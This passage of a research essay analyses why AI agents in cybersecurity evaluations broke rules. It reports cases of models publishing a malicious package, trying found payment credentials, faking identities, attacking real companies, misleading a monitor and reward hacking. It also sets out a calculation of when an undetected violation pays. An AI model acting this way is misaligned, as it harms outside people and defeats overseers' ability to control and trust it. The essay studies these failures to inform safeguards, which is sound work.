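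| Claude Mythos 5 | Fewer than 70 actions | Chose its plan between actions 60 and 69 of about 1,880 |

Three of the four incidents therefore followed the failure or loss of the permitted route. Mythos 5 is the exception, and its conduct was the most worrying. It decided early on to publish a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems later installed. Obstacles it met later made its methods more extreme. When it could not register an account, it looked for other ways to get one, including trying to use payment credentials it had found.

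These timelines can make the evidence for premise 4 look stronger than it is. A run ends when the agent finds the answer, so any agent still working at action 1,800 must have failed until then. Even if the chance of breaking a rule were small and constant at each action, agents would break rules only in runs where they had not yet succeeded. To show that failure raised the chance, researchers would need to compare how often agents break rules after failing with how often they do so at the same stage when ordinary work is going well.

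The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar incident in its *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

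Some of the prompts contained a mistake that made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits. AISI thinks this pushed agents toward forbidden methods, but it also found the same behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed. It has not said how often the behavior occurred in each case, so the effect of the mistake is unknown.

A third incident fits premise 4 poorly. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) reports that many of these agents already had the answers, which they had obtained by unauthorized means, and continued because they expected someone to check how they had found them and wanted to defeat that check. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check. Running out of ways to get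 the answers therefore doesn't explain why these agents continued.

### Mistaken beliefs

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and to models believing they were in a simulation. If that were the whole explanation, the models would not have knowingly broken any rule. The September assessment withdrew this explanation because the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

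Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly attributed only about 1% to real systems. When the researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, the model acknowledged more often that it might be real but continued at about the same rate. Only an unambiguous statement that the systems were real stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

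Its judgment also clearly deteriorated within this single run. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the model published the package. However, the decline began once the model had committed to a plan, not after a long series of failures.

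The effect of a reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise followed a similar pattern. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after it. The researchers saw the same effect in the other two incidents they studied closely. This supports premise 5 more than premise 4, since a model's earlier conduct seems to make it more likely to continue in the same way. It also suggests that a constraint stated only at the start of an overnight run may have little effect by the end.

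### Unclear permissions

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company, but the company had almost the same name as the fictional one, and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the moment with small changes. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model did anything to the site from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

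Unclear permission therefore explains much of what happened with this model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a very similar case, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

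Failure and unclear permission can together lead to rule-breaking. Opus 4.7 started looking for other systems only after about 1,800 unsuccessful actions. The one it found had a similar name, which gave it a reason to think it was allowed. The ambiguity would have done no harm if its first approach had worked.

### Why breaking a rule can pay

Baum (2026) offers a more general explanation in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. In training, an agent earns reward for completing its task and loses reward if a monitor detects a violation. If the monitor misses enough violations, the agent earns more on average by breaking the rules, so training makes this behavior more common.

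A simple calculation shows how this relates to exhaustion. Let *h* be the chance that honest work succeeds, *v* the chance that breaking a rule succeeds, *d* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Success earns a reward of 1. Breaking the rule then pays if

*v* − *dF* > *h*.

Suppose that breaking the rule succeeds 90% of the time and that the penalty is 5:

| Honest success | Detection | Average reward for honest work | Average reward for breaking the rule |
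|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The first two rows reproduce premise 4. Honest work is the better choice until its chance of success falls below 40%, when breaking the rule becomes the better choice, although neither the rule nor the monitor has changed. In the third row, better monitoring makes breaking the rule the worse choice even when honest work is very unlikely to succeed. In the last row, the agent has become better at avoiding the monitor, and breaking the rule is the better choice even though honest work usually succeeds. Baum warns that further training can have this effect, in which case the agent would break rules early in a run as well as late.

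The calculation describes what training rewards, and an agent need not make it during a run. Violations can increase during a run only if the agent met failing tasks in training, tried violations there, and learned to recognize the same situation later. Baum's argument also assumes that the monitor is imperfect and that rewards shape behavior more strongly than other training does. Safety training may not be enough, because an agent can learn to follow rules only in situations that resemble that training.

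Some evidence supports the worry about monitors. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing detected hacks can teach a model to hack in ways that the monitor misses. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read what the model wrote about being in a simulation and about 50% when it could not.

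In Anthropic's training runs, however, the share of attempts in which Mythos 5 argued its way around a constraint fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% at the end. For Anthropic's newer models, the share stayed about level. The classifier used to count these cases could have missed subtler ones, but it found no increase of the kind one would expect from Baum's analysis.

### Habits learned in training

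If training has already taught a model to cheat, it may do so on its first attempt, before anything has failed. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a model trained on a task with limited resources. Training increased both the real work the model completed and how often it used resources without permission. Since the model's honest abilities were improving as violations rose, running out of permitted options can't have been the cause.

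Such habits can spread to new tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. The models learned to cheat, and then also cheated in test environments with a different structure. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in a similar way and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, where no honest solution existed. This model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models given the same task did so in any run.

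That comparison suggests that running out of permitted options can prompt a model to break rules, but that training largely determines whether it does. In another of Anthropic's simulations, where the only solution required exceeding the permitted limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The models did this only when they had concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

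The two explanations can overlap, because a model can run out of permitted options during training. Some of Mythos 5's training tasks were faulty and had no available solution. The model sometimes responded by inventing data or guessing passwords, and reasoned that this was acceptable because the website was fake. This happened in only about 0.025% of its training attempts, and Anthropic could not establish that this behavior caused the later incident. But if training rewards a model for such behavior on impossible tasks, the model could learn the response to failure that premise 4 describes.

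### A permitted way to stop

Some agents cheat much less when they can give up without penalty. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an impossible task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up too soon.

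Anthropic's replays had a similar result. When the internal research model could end its task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times before its run ended, but the command did not work. For these two models, the danger when permitted options failed came largely from the lack of a permitted way to stop.

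Gans and Holden use economic theory to arrive at the same remedy. If an agent can erase the evidence of a violation, larger penalties won't deter it, but a reward for stopping can, because it reduces what the agent gains by breaking the rule. In the second row of the calculation above, a reward of 0.5 for reporting that the task can't be done would exceed the agent's expected reward of 0.4 from a violation.

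Many improvement loops tell the agent never to stop. A loop could instead accept "no worthwhile change found" as a valid result for a cycle and end the run after several such results in a row.
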